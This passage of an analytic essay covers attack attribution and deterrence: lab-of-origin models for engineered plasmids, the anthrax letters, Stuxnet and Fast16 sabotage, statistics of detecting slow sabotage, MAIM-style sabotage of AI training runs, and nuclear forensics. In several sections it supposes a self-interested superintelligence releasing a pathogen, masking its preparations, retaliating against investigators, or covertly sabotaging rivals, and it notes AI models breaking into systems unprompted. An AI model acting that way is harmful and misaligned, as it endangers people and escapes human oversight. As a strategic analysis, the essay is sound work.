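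*A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained and tested on about 82,000 plasmids. The model processed each sequence as a series of recurring DNA motifs, much as a language model processes words, and also used simple traits such as the temperature at which the host cells grew. It attributed each plasmid to one of 1,313 laboratories or to an "unknown" category that pooled laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids. Alley and colleagues didn't split plasmids derived from one another between the training and test data, so that the model couldn't score well just by recognising near-copies.

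In *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*, Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021) instead compared stretches of DNA directly. Their program also shows which fragments led to its answer, so a human expert can check them.

Researchers then held a public competition using Alley and colleagues' data, and 299 teams submitted predictions. Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge*, report that the winner greatly improved on earlier results and that averaging the four prizewinning models did slightly better still:

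| Study | Right laboratory ranked first | Right laboratory in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70% | 85% |
| Wang and colleagues | 76% | 85% |
| Crook and colleagues, winning team | 82% | 95% |
| Crook and colleagues, four models combined | 83% | 95% |

The first study used a smaller dataset, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. BLAST, the standard tool for finding similar DNA sequences, had already ranked the right laboratory first in just over 65% of cases, so the model of Alley and colleagues was only a modest improvement, while the competition produced a much larger one. *PlasmidGPT* (2026), a language model trained on 153,208 plasmids, has since achieved the best results yet.

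### How far can investigators trust a match?

Investigators have to combine a DNA match with other evidence, so they need to know how often the model is right when it gives a probability of 90%. The probabilities from Alley and colleagues' model were off by 4.7 percentage points on average, which a simple correction reduced to 1.6. The competition rewarded teams for ranking the right laboratory in the top ten and did not penalise inaccurate probabilities. The average error was 23.5 points for three of the four prizewinning models. Crook and colleagues therefore regard the rankings as more informative than the probabilities, but investigators need probabilities to use Bayes' rule.

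The models may be more useful for clearing suspects. The competition winner could produce a list of 11 laboratories that included the right one 95% of the time. The combined model needed a list of 177 out of 1,314 to reach 99%, which would still clear more than 1,100. Ruling out innocent laboratories lowers q, an innocent party's risk of retaliation, even if investigators never identify the guilty one.

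All these figures apply only when the designer's laboratory is in the model's database. Suppose a model ranks the right laboratory first 82% of the time in such cases. If there is a 50% chance that the designer is in the database, the model's first choice will be right only 41% of the time, and if the chance is 10%, about 8% of the time. The "unknown" category could indicate that the designer is missing, but models learn it from small laboratories that did deposit plasmids, which may look nothing like a secret weapons programme. Crook and colleagues acknowledge this as an important weakness.

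Alley and colleagues also created a plasmid from parts designed by two laboratories that their model had been trained to recognize. The model gave "unknown" a probability of about 35%, one laboratory 3% and the other 0.3%. When the researchers examined the plasmid piece by piece, the probability for each laboratory peaked around the parts it had designed. The model could therefore help trace the parts to their designers, but not identify whoever had put them together.

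### From plasmids to pathogens

In the Bulletin article, Crook, Anemone Franz and Aaron Maiwald consider the shortage of data a major obstacle. Few genomes of engineered pathogens are public, and a model trained mainly on plasmids will at best have limited accuracy on them. The laboratories that work with the most dangerous organisms are largely missing from archives such as Addgene. Crook and colleagues recommend collecting these laboratories' sequences under strict access controls, because the collection would itself be a security risk. As an intermediate step, they suggest using viral vectors, which are viruses modified to carry genes without reproducing. Addgene has just over 1,000 of these, and they estimate that a very capable system would need 10 to 100 times as many.

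They doubt that anyone could collect sequences from secret laboratories, so they suggest identifying the country or region rather than the laboratory. Researchers in the same region may share methods, which could reveal roughly where a covert laboratory is. A model by Alley and colleagues distinguished American plasmids from foreign ones 84% of the time and ranked the right country first out of 33 for 76% of the foreign ones. But it did worse on countries that had deposited few plasmids, and a state with a secret weapons programme may well share little of its biological research.

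A careful designer might also plant a false signature, as the hackers behind Olympic Destroyer did. The first organism a superintelligence designed might have no familiar signature, since there would be no earlier designs of its own to match it to.

More recent work has begun to address pathogens directly. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran a competition from March 2026 with $180,000 in prizes. Contestants first had to identify pathogens in complex environmental samples, then determine the origin of engineered ones from physical, chemical or design signatures, according to DARPA's *Bio Attribution Challenge*. The agency announced the final prizes on 1 July in *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026). That month, in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense called on the United States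 to invest in AI for tracing biological attacks. In August, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues wrote that AI research had not yet given the country an effective attribution capability.

### Who ordered the release?

Identifying the laboratory that designed an organism doesn't prove that the laboratory released it, because a thief, a customer or a former colleague could have used its material. Nielsen and Voigt again use the Unabomber as an example, noting that finding a Duracell battery in a bomb doesn't implicate a Duracell employee.

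In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious group in Oregon, poisoned 751 people by contaminating salad bars with salmonella. Investigators traced the strain to a commercial supplier, which had done nothing wrong. They solved the case because an insider pointed them to the group and they matched the strain to a culture tube in its secret laboratory.

The 2001 anthrax letters were harder to solve. They killed five people, sickened 17 others and carried Islamist slogans. Geneticists found rare mutations in the spores, which helped investigators trace them to a flask at an American army laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. But many people had access to material from that flask. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former Fort Detrick scientist. In 2008 the Justice Department cleared him and named an army scientist, Bruce Ivins, as the culprit. Ivins had died by suicide before prosecutors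 could charge him, so the case against him never went to trial.

The government took almost seven years to give an official answer, and some people still dispute it. The inquiry cost about $100 million, according to Alley and colleagues. The National Academy of Sciences later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Sequencing the anthrax genome properly would have cost $500,000 at the time, and it is far cheaper now. But a sequence can't show who opened a flask, so investigators needed laboratory records, interviews and evidence of the suspect's movements.

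A contagious disease is even harder to trace than anthrax sent by post. A letter has a postmark, and the anthrax inside stays close to the envelope's route. By the time anyone recognises a pandemic, the person who started it may have left the area, and the disease may have reached several countries.

If a state is behind an attack, intercepted messages or a defector may reveal who ordered it. Such evidence doesn't fade as the disease spreads and may become easier to find, as it did in Sverdlovsk after the Soviet Union collapsed. However, identifying the attacker fifteen years later deters only a leader who expects to be punished that long afterwards.

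### Would a disease threaten its maker?

The political scientist Yelena Biberman argues in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, 2025) that genetically engineered weapons would be nearly impossible to deter. They could take too many forms for any government to prepare for them all. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a release could go unnoticed, and investigators might never find out who was responsible. Biberman also points to the many possible sources, including at least 69 laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens that are operating, under construction or planned. Only one of the 27 countries with such laboratories effectively oversees research with possible military uses.

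False accusations also make attribution harder. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of funding laboratories in Ukraine that planned to spread disease through migratory birds. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese officials suggested that the virus might have leaked from an American army laboratory. Biberman warns that governments may stop taking such alarms seriously. Even a correct accusation might then fail to persuade allies.

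One reply is that a contagious disease may come back to harm whoever released it, an effect known as blowback. The State Department used this argument against the Russian story, since nobody could stop infected birds from endangering Russia and its neighbours. Blowback deters even when attribution fails, because the attacker suffers either way. Suppose, as before, that a state would gain 10 from an attack and lose 50 from retaliation. Without blowback, the threat of retaliation deters only if attacking raises the chance of retaliation by more than 20 percentage points. If the attacker would also lose 8 from the disease, it gains only 2 from the attack, and an increase of more than 4 points is enough.

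Historical evidence is mixed on whether the risk of blowback restrains the use of biological weapons. When President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, he warned that their effects might be uncontrollable. But he also thought they had little military value, and he hoped that giving them up would make it easier to defend the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. A workshop report by the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026) found no good explanation for the near-total absence of biological attacks. It notes that deterrence seems weak and that the taboo against these weapons may be stronger than people assume. The risk of blowback also does little to restrain groups that don't care whether they survive, or the use of diseases that don't spread between people, such as anthrax.

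A state could reduce blowback by protecting its own people beforehand, but its preparations might give it away. It would need many scientists, factory workers and medical staff to develop a vaccine and give it to millions of people, who would then carry antibodies to a disease with no recorded cases. A suspiciously mild outbreak would be evidence too. Suppose a guilty state would have a mild outbreak 80% of the time and an innocent one 5% of the time. A mild outbreak would then raise the probability that a state was responsible from 5% to 46%. But this evidence also has innocent explanations. The Pentagon's Safe Genes programme develops protection against the misuse of gene editing, and an outsider might struggle to tell such defensive research from preparation for an attack.

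Both replies still apply to a superintelligence that serves a government, as long as the government cares about its people. They are weaker for a superintelligence that acts for itself, because it can't be infected and needs no vaccine. A pandemic could still harm it if it relied on people to run power stations, repair hardware or make chips. If it lost labour worth 8, it would face the same restraint as the state in the example. If machines did most of that work and it lost only 1, the attack would be worth 9 to it. It would then be deterred only if attacking raised its risk of retaliation by more than 18 points, almost as much as without blowback.

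A superintelligence's preparations would also be harder to interpret. Before releasing a disease, it might automate power stations and stockpile spare parts, but it could have ordinary commercial reasons to do both. A government is a less likely culprit if its country suffers terribly in a pandemic, but that suffering would be only weak evidence that a superintelligence was innocent if it no longer needed the people there.

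Investigators would still have physical evidence to look for, because a superintelligence can't make an organism with software alone. It would need a laboratory, materials, and people or robots to do the work, all of which could leave traces, including in the records of companies that make DNA to order. This would be true even if the superintelligence had little to fear from the disease. But investigators would have to reach the evidence before the superintelligence could retaliate against the search or deny them access.

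## What if the victim never notices that it was attacked?

Investigators look for an attacker only after somebody suspects an attack. In slow sabotage, the attacker does a little harm at a time so the victim blames bad luck, wear or its own incompetence. If this works, the attacker's risk of retaliation is close to zero, even if the victim's forensics are excellent. The victim may also spend months trying to fix parts that work properly.

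The United States tried this on Iran's nuclear programme before it used computer code. According to the Belfer Center's *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes*, the CIA recruited insiders to supply Iran with faulty goods, and in 2006 some power supplies for its centrifuges blew up because Americans had tampered with them before delivery. These efforts had little effect, and the next attempt was Stuxnet.

### Stuxnet

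A centrifuge spins uranium gas at supersonic speed to separate the isotopes needed for reactor fuel or bombs. Iran's main model, the IR-1, was an old design that often broke. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials who put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year. The plant therefore had a protection system that shut off broken machines and let the others keep running. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) points out that press photographs of the control room show grey dots on the screens, each marking a centrifuge out of action. Operators were used to these dots, so a few more would not have caused alarm.

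A Dutch mole installed the first version of Stuxnet in the autumn of 2007, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran*. The malware took over the centrifuges' protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop on the operators' screens, then closed valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges.

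The code monitored the centrifuges and stopped before many of them failed. Langner thinks the attackers held back because Iranian engineers would easily have found the cause if hundreds had broken at once. The attackers probably raised the pressure to weaken the rotors so that they would break later, when the attack was no longer running. Destroying every centrifuge in operation would also have gained the attackers little, because by the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 running and another 5,000 in stock.

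A second version, released in 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. It raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, then about a month later slowed the rotors almost to a stop and brought them back up to speed. This version suspended the normal control program rather than replaying recordings, so any display would have gone on showing the last normal speed. Staff might have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

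*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) describes how the Iranians reacted, based on interviews with officials involved in the operation. Intercepted messages showed that they were mystified when centrifuges began spinning out of control in 2008. The attackers expected them to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence", and varied the attacks to avoid creating a pattern. When a few machines failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage. They also fired people. Eventually they distrusted their instruments so much that they posted staff in the plant to report by radio what they saw.

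In July 2009 an engineer at Neda, an Iranian control-systems company that the attackers had infected, came close to discovering Stuxnet. He wrote on a Siemens user forum that all his company's computers were showing the same error. Zetter recounts in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* that the engineer correctly suspected a virus that spread through flash drives, but he and his colleagues scanned their machines and found nothing.

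International inspectors noticed in January 2010 that centrifuges were failing at an unprecedented rate, and the Iranian technicians seemed as puzzled as the inspectors. People outside the plant discovered the attack. On 17 June 2010, according to Zetter (2011), Sergey Ulasen of VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, read a report about a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. His company found the malicious files while trying to fix the computer. Larger security companies and Langner's team then worked out what the code was for. By then the code had been in Iran for almost three years.

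Their analysis did not establish who was responsible. The American and Israeli role became widely known because officials talked, and Sanger published their account two years after the discovery. Parts of that account are doubtful. His sources said a programming error had let Stuxnet escape on the laptop of an engineer who had connected it to the centrifuges. Langner calls this technically impossible, because an infected controller didn't contain the part of the code that spread. He thinks contractors carried Stuxnet to their other clients.

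The amount of damage Stuxnet did is uncertain too, even though outsiders have its code. Sanger's sources said that it disabled almost 1,000 centrifuges shortly after its discovery in 2010. But inspection reports show Iran replacing about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010, and Albright and colleagues could not rule out bad manufacturing as the cause. American officials estimated that the operation delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, which some experts doubted because enrichment recovered quickly. Sanger said in *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (WGBH, 2012) that nobody will ever know whether Iran would otherwise have built much better centrifuges.

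### Sabotaging the results

Another attack from the same period may have escaped notice for much longer. Fast16, a program from about 2005, falsified computer simulations of nuclear explosions, probably Iran's. Symantec's *Fast16* explains that the malware stayed inactive until the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only when an implosion bomb compresses it. It then lowered the pressure that the simulation reported, slightly at first and more as the density rose. In one version, the reduction would reach 99% at a density of 60. If the reduction grew linearly, the reported pressure was about 3% too low at a density of 31 and 10% too low at 33.

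Fast16's false results would have led engineers to conclude that a working design was failing. The physicist David Albright told Zero Day that changes of 1–5% would probably not have looked unusual to them. Trying another computer wouldn't have helped, because Fast16 spread through the local network and falsified results on the other machines too. Symantec is less sure that experts would have missed the inconsistencies. The attackers seem to have added support for an old version of the simulation software after supporting a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had gone back to the old version in the hope of better results. If so, the engineers knew that something was wrong but blamed the software.

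Somebody uploaded Fast16 to a malware-scanning site in 2017. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne found it there in 2019 but could not work out what it did. He and Vitaly Kamluk eventually figured it out using AI and announced their findings in April 2026. Fast16 is a closer precedent than Stuxnet for sabotaging an AI training run, because it broke no machinery and the victim saw only disappointing results.

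### Explosions and cut cables

Sometimes the damage is obvious, but people disagree about whether it was deliberate or who caused it. On 26 September 2022, explosions ruptured three of the four Nord Stream gas pipelines between Russia and Germany. Seismic stations recorded the blasts and Swedish investigators found traces of explosives, which left little doubt that it was sabotage. Many people in the West first suspected Russia, while Russia accused the United States and Britain. German prosecutors came to suspect a group of Ukrainians who had hired a yacht. Ukraine's government denied involvement.

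Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024 without charging anybody. In October 2025 a Polish court refused to hand over one suspect to Germany. Italy extradited another the following month, and at the start of 2026 he was in German custody and had not yet stood trial. After more than three years, no court had convicted anyone of carrying out the attack or established who ordered it.

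The main dispute over damage to cables on the Baltic seabed is about intent. Worldwide, ships' anchors and fishing gear damage more than a hundred undersea cables in an ordinary year, so a broken cable is weak evidence of an attack. On 25 December 2024 the tanker *Eagle S*, which had sailed from Russia, dragged its anchor across a power cable and several data cables between Finland and its neighbours. Finnish prosecutors charged the captain and two officers, who said it was an accident. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case because the damage occurred outside Finnish territorial waters, without deciding whether the crew had acted on purpose. The prosecutors appealed, and the appeal was pending at the start of 2026.

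Swedish prosecutors reached a clearer answer about another ship, the *Vezhen*, which damaged a cable between Sweden and Latvia in January 2025. They seized it on suspicion of sabotage but released it about a week later, after concluding that bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship had caused the damage. They were able to board the ship and examine its anchor. If an attacker used a badly maintained ship to make sabotage look like an accident, the same kind of inspection might not expose it.

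### How long does a small loss take to show?

Suppose a facility's yearly output varies at random around a known average, with a standard deviation of σ, and sabotage lowers it by δ a year. An average over n years varies much less, by σ/√n. The loss therefore stands out at z standard deviations when δ = z × σ/√n, which means that the victim needs about

n = (zσ/δ)²

yearly observations. Take a loss of 2%, a standard deviation of 5% and a threshold of three standard deviations, which an honest run of bad luck would reach about once in 740 tries. Then n = (3 × 5/2)², or about 56 years. Even after 56 years the victim has only an even chance of crossing the threshold, because good luck may hide part of the loss. To have an 84% chance, it needs 100 years.

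If the saboteur causes the same 2% loss at 100 comparable facilities, and their outputs vary independently, one year of data is enough to detect it. The average output across the facilities has a standard deviation of only 0.5%, so the loss is four standard deviations. But independence is a strong assumption. If a shared cause, such as a common supplier, makes all the outputs rise and fall together with a standard deviation of 1%, the loss can't exceed two standard deviations in a single year, however many facilities are included.

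A saboteur would therefore choose few targets, and ones whose output is erratic. If it attacks only one of the 100 facilities, their combined output falls by 0.02%. The owner could test each facility separately, but the damaged one would take 56 years to stand out. Each year there would also be about a 13% chance that at least one untouched facility crossed the threshold by chance.

An attacker can also do more total harm before it is discovered by doing less each year. Halving the yearly loss to 1% raises the time to discovery from 56 years to 225, so the total harm done by then doubles, from about 1.1 years' output to 2.25. But even at 2%, the victim loses only about a week's output each year. A loss that small would hardly matter in a race lasting decades, but it could matter between superintelligences only days apart, as in some of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples.

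The defender's best move is to reduce σ. Halving it cuts the wait from 56 years to 14, and measuring something closer to the cause can cut it much further. Stuxnet's second version ran the rotors 34% too fast, which an uncompromised speed sensor would have revealed within minutes. But the attacker must not be able to reach the sensor or any machines the defender uses for comparison. Iran used a crude version of this when it had people sit in the plant with radios. A superintelligence could repeat part of a calculation on isolated hardware from a different supplier. Comparing many copies of itself might not work if they all ran the same compromised software, as the engineers' computers did in the Fast16 attack.

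Counting incidents can also reveal a campaign. If a sea averages one accidental cable cut a year, four or more in one year would happen by chance only about once in 50 years. Such a cluster would justify suspicion, but it wouldn't show which cuts were deliberate, and a court has to judge each crew separately.

A victim can also notice a loss without knowing that an attack caused it. At a failure rate of 10% a year, about 220 of the roughly 8,700 centrifuges installed at Natanz in late 2009 would have failed in three months. Iran lost 1,000, far more than normal failures would explain. Both the Iranians and the inspectors noticed, but they didn't know it was an attack. Better detection may even weaken deterrence if the newly noticed attacks appear to come from the wrong party, as in the example of Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia.

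### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues describe deterring bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their ladder of escalation begins with espionage and covert sabotage, which they compare to Stuxnet, and continues through open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems to missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

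Covert sabotage protects the saboteur from reprisals, but it also hides the warning that deterrence needs. Suppose a training run costs 30 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. It fails 20% of the time without sabotage and 80% of the time with it. A state that thinks there is only a 5% chance of sabotage starts the run, and a rival secretly ruins it. After the failure, the state raises its estimate that the run was sabotaged to only 17%. If it assumes that a rival that sabotaged this run would also sabotage the next, a second attempt is still worth about 40 more than it costs. The state therefore tries again, undeterred by the sabotage that ruined its first run.

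Now suppose the state had put the chance of sabotage at 60%, because everyone knew that rivals were ready to sabotage such projects. The same failed run raises its estimate to 86%, and another attempt is no longer worth the cost. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' demand that readiness to sabotage be common knowledge. However, the state would draw the same conclusion if its run had failed by bad luck, and it might then give up for no reason or retaliate against somebody who had done nothing.

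The state in this example needs to believe that somebody sabotaged it, but doesn't need to know who. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make this point in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, in reply to critics who compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM, rivals act beforehand to stop a threatening project. The risk of sabotage can therefore deter "regardless of whether the sabotage can be attributed".

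Elsewhere in the essay, they also expect sabotage to send a message. If states haven't agreed on what is forbidden, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". For that to work, the victim has to notice the sabotage and understand what provoked it. A state whose training run fails can't tell whether a rival objected to its use of automated AI researchers, to the size of its data centre or to its being ahead at all. Unless it knows what would make the sabotage stop, it has no reason to change its behaviour, which is Schelling's point about assurances again. To negotiate, it must also know who the saboteur is. The saboteur could explain itself in private, but it could then no longer plausibly deny the attack to the state most likely to strike back.

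*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that states might be afraid to sabotage a nuclear power, since the United States suggested in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Such a threat depends on identifying the attacker, even if MAIM doesn't. Good forensics would therefore help the leading state deter saboteurs, which would weaken MAIM. Poor forensics would make covert sabotage safer, but would also make it harder for the target to tell what the sabotage was meant to communicate. One option for sabotage in Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is to secretly hire local criminals to cut a data centre's fibre-optic cables, which would hide the sponsor behind people with their own motive.

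### Watching a rival's progress

A state that relies on sabotage also has a detection problem, because it must first recognise that a rival is making a bid for dominance. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or might miss a new model design that needs few chips. Arnold notes that DeepSeek's R1, which cost much less to develop than its American competitors, surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

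The first kind of error raises q and the second lowers p, so both weaken deterrence. Arnold also fears that a state will strike first if it expects its rival to misread it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce them. They also expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice.

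*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the AI safety group Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the plan for inspections is circular. States are supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. A rival can also advance in steps too small for any one to justify an attack.

According to the essay, covert sabotage is also unlikely to stay hidden. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would plausibly notice interference well before the end and could go back to an earlier saved version. At best, the saboteur would delay the project. In war games the essay describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly.

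This seems to conflict with Hendrycks and colleagues' view that the unpredictability of training gives saboteurs cover, but both can be right about different measurements. A developer may be able to predict closely how its model's average error will fall during training, so σ is small and crude interference shows quickly. But MIRI's essay itself says that developers haven't been able to predict how good the next model will be at a particular skill, such as finding software flaws. For such skills σ is large, and a saboteur that weakened only one of them might go unnoticed. The saboteur would also struggle to tell whether a mediocre model resulted from its sabotage, bad luck or a rival hiding its best results.

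The mere suspicion of sabotage can also do harm. Delaney points out that China could plant hidden malicious behaviour in an American model or merely claim to have done so, and that either might stop the United States from trusting the model with military work. After Stuxnet came to light, Iranian engineers had reason to distrust their equipment whether or not it was infected. Whoever openly claims to have sabotaged a rival gives up anonymity, and a rival with good enough forensics might show that the claim was false. A rival that can't rule out sabotage has to search for an attack that may never have happened.

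## Are larger attacks easier to trace?

Slow sabotage is hard to notice because it does little harm at a time. An attack that wrecked a city or crippled a superintelligence would be obvious, and several scholars think it would also be easier to trace. If so, investigators are most likely to trace the attacks that are most worth deterring.

Larger attacks are easier to trace partly because they take more people, time and preparation, and so leave more evidence. Victims also work much harder to solve a serious attack than a minor one. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued along these lines in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that deterrence can protect the most valuable targets from cyberattack even though it fails to stop many minor intrusions. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, adds that the number of possible culprits shrinks as attacks become more severe, because fewer parties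 are capable of them. He also argues that tracing is easier when an attacker wants something from its victim, because it has to reveal what it wants.

### The record of terrorist attacks

The best-known evidence comes from terrorism. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) asked whether a state could secretly give terrorists a nuclear bomb and escape retaliation. Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, so they looked at how often the perpetrators of conventional attacks were known. Their data covered more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*.

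| Attacks | Share attributed to a perpetrator |
|---|---|
| 0–4 deaths | 40% |
| 100 deaths or more | 73% |
| 10 deaths or more, in the United States or a major ally | 97% |

Lieber and Press explain the pattern by the effort put into investigations. In *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a Belfer Center summary for policymakers, they credit phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine police work and tips from allies with helping to identify attackers. The United States had firmly attributed the 11 September 2001 attacks to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them.

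Lieber and Press then consider whether the terrorists could be traced to their sponsor. A state would trust a nuclear bomb only to a competent group that it had worked with for years. There are few such groups, and most have only one or two sponsors. Of the states that sponsored terrorism in 2013, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material for one. They conclude that giving terrorists a bomb would be as suicidal as launching it directly, so states won't do it.

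*The Sham of All Fears* explains that the 97% represents 36 of 37 attacks. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. A reader of that article asked how many of the attributions depended on the group claiming responsibility. Claims are unlikely to account for all of them, because most terrorist attacks go unclaimed, according to *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (2016).

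A bigger problem is that many terrorists don't mind being identified, whereas a state would give away a bomb only if it expected to stay hidden. Suppose 90 of 100 large attacks come from groups that make little effort to hide, and investigators identify 99% of those. The other ten come from attackers who hide carefully, and investigators identify half. The overall rate is then 94%, even though a careful attacker has a 50% chance of escaping identification. Lieber and Press's figures are therefore good evidence that investigators try harder after large attacks, but weaker evidence of how often they would identify an attacker that acted only because it expected to stay hidden.

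The inference about states has gaps too. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, finds it persuasive but notes that it assumes the material came from a state rather than an individual such as A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani nuclear scientist who sold weapons technology abroad. In *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers theft likelier than a deliberate gift. The world had about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the time, and a crude bomb needs a tiny fraction of that. Tracing stolen uranium to its owner would identify a victim of the theft, not the attacker, though some strategists would still hold the owner responsible.

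Another reader suggested that a guilty state could blame a rogue part of its own security forces. Press replied that no leader sane enough to be deterred would risk his country by relying on his enemies' mercy. The excuse might be more believable if the owner of a superintelligence said its AI had acted on its own, since AI models have already broken into real computer systems without anyone telling them to.

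A larger attack can also bring the attacker larger gains, which can outweigh the effect of better attribution. Suppose a victim punishes everyone it identifies, and punishes an innocent party 5% of the time. If attribution improves from 40% to 97%, p − q rises from 0.35 to 0.92, which makes the same punishment about 2.6 times as effective. But if the large attack is worth ten times as much to the attacker as the small one, the punishment still has to be almost four times as heavy. A victim can punish that heavily if it has nuclear weapons and is angry enough to use them. Blagden points out that the United States attributed the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures to North Korea and still failed to deter it, but he thinks we can learn little from this about severe attacks because the hack did little damage.

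### From debris to a candidate source

After a nuclear explosion, investigators would also have physical evidence. Nuclear forensics means analysing nuclear material or explosion debris to work out what it is and where it came from. American scientists used such methods to detect the first Soviet nuclear test, according to The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*. During the Cold War, analysts usually knew whose bomb they were studying and wanted to know how it worked, but after an anonymous explosion they would have to work out whose it was.

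A nuclear explosion gives off light, radiation, an electromagnetic pulse and pressure waves, according to *Nuclear Forensics*, a briefing from Idaho National Laboratory (Chichester, 2024). Seismic stations around the world can register the shock within about ten minutes. These first signals help show that the explosion was nuclear and how powerful it was.

Teams then collect fallout from the ground and the air. Laboratories dissolve the samples, separate the chemical elements and measure their isotopes, which are forms of an element that differ in mass. Splitting atoms leave fragments in proportions that depend on the fuel and on the energy of the neutrons that split it, so analysts can tell whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium. They can also find clues in the unburnt fuel to how it was enriched or what kind of reactor it came from, and use its decay products to work out how long ago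 it was last purified. Analysts also model possible bombs on computers to see which design would have left this debris.

Two American scientific societies estimated how long each step would take in the American Physical Society and AAAS's *Nuclear Forensics* (2008):

| Question | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Was the explosion nuclear? | An hour or less |
| Was the fuel uranium or plutonium? | Hours to days |
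| How old was the material, and how was it made? | A week to months |
| What was the bomb's design? | Weeks to months |

American laboratories have become faster since then, but a government under pressure to retaliate could still have to wait weeks for the most useful results.

To identify a suspect from these measurements, analysts compare them with samples of material from known factories and reactors, records of earlier tests, and simulated results for bombs that nobody has tested. Some countries are building libraries of their own nuclear materials, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares to police DNA databases. Even an incomplete collection can rule out some sources. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) calls a comprehensive worldwide set "impossible and unnecessary", because analysts who understand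 how each production method marks its products can predict what a missing sample would look like.

The measurement that distinguishes two sources varies from case to case. Chichester describes an exercise in which laboratories from 19 countries compared two batches of uranium pellets made from the same ingredients by different processes. Impurities and physical features distinguished the batches, but the isotopes were too similar, so a library that recorded only isotopes would have been little help.

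As with engineered DNA, even a perfect match would identify the maker, who may not be the attacker. Press complains that the Washington debate focuses too much on isotopes when intelligence sources have a much better record. The National Academies accept that police and intelligence work may matter at least as much as forensics. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) warns that better forensics may still not deter anonymous attacks.

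Nuclear attacks are relatively traceable because bombs need rare materials that states almost always own. This has little to do with how many people a bomb kills. If a superintelligence found an equally destructive weapon made from common materials, investigators would not have rare materials to trace.

### Inferring the attacker from its aims

Blagden argues that a coercer's demand can help identify it, even without physical evidence. He defines coercion as imposing costs on somebody to change their behaviour, and a coercer has to reveal the change it wants in order to get it. If only one party would benefit from that change, the demand identifies the attacker. If several would, the victim still knows something they all value, and Blagden thinks the victim can deter them by threatening it.

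Blagden's main example is Stuxnet. Iran could suspect Israel, the United States or one of their allies without advanced forensics, since all of them wanted to slow its nuclear programme. It apparently retaliated against several of them, through cyberattacks on American banks and Saudi Arabia's state oil company in 2012 and through armed groups hostile to Israel. Blagden argues that Iran failed to deter such attacks because it was militarily weak, not because it was unsure who was responsible.

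Even a spy may have to reveal its interests to benefit from what it steals. Blagden says that China incorporated stolen data on the American F-35 fighter into its own aircraft and radar, which exposed the purpose of the theft. A superintelligence that stole a rival's research might hide the theft more easily, because it could use the ideas internally without building anything its rivals could inspect.

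*Honing Cyber Attribution* objects that motives are so common in cyberspace that asking who benefits can lead investigators to blame the innocent. A motive is evidence against a suspect only if the other suspects are less likely to have it. If B, C and D would all gain equally from A abandoning a project, an anonymous demand that A abandon it leaves each as likely to be guilty as before. If only B would gain, C has a reason to make the demand in order to frame B.

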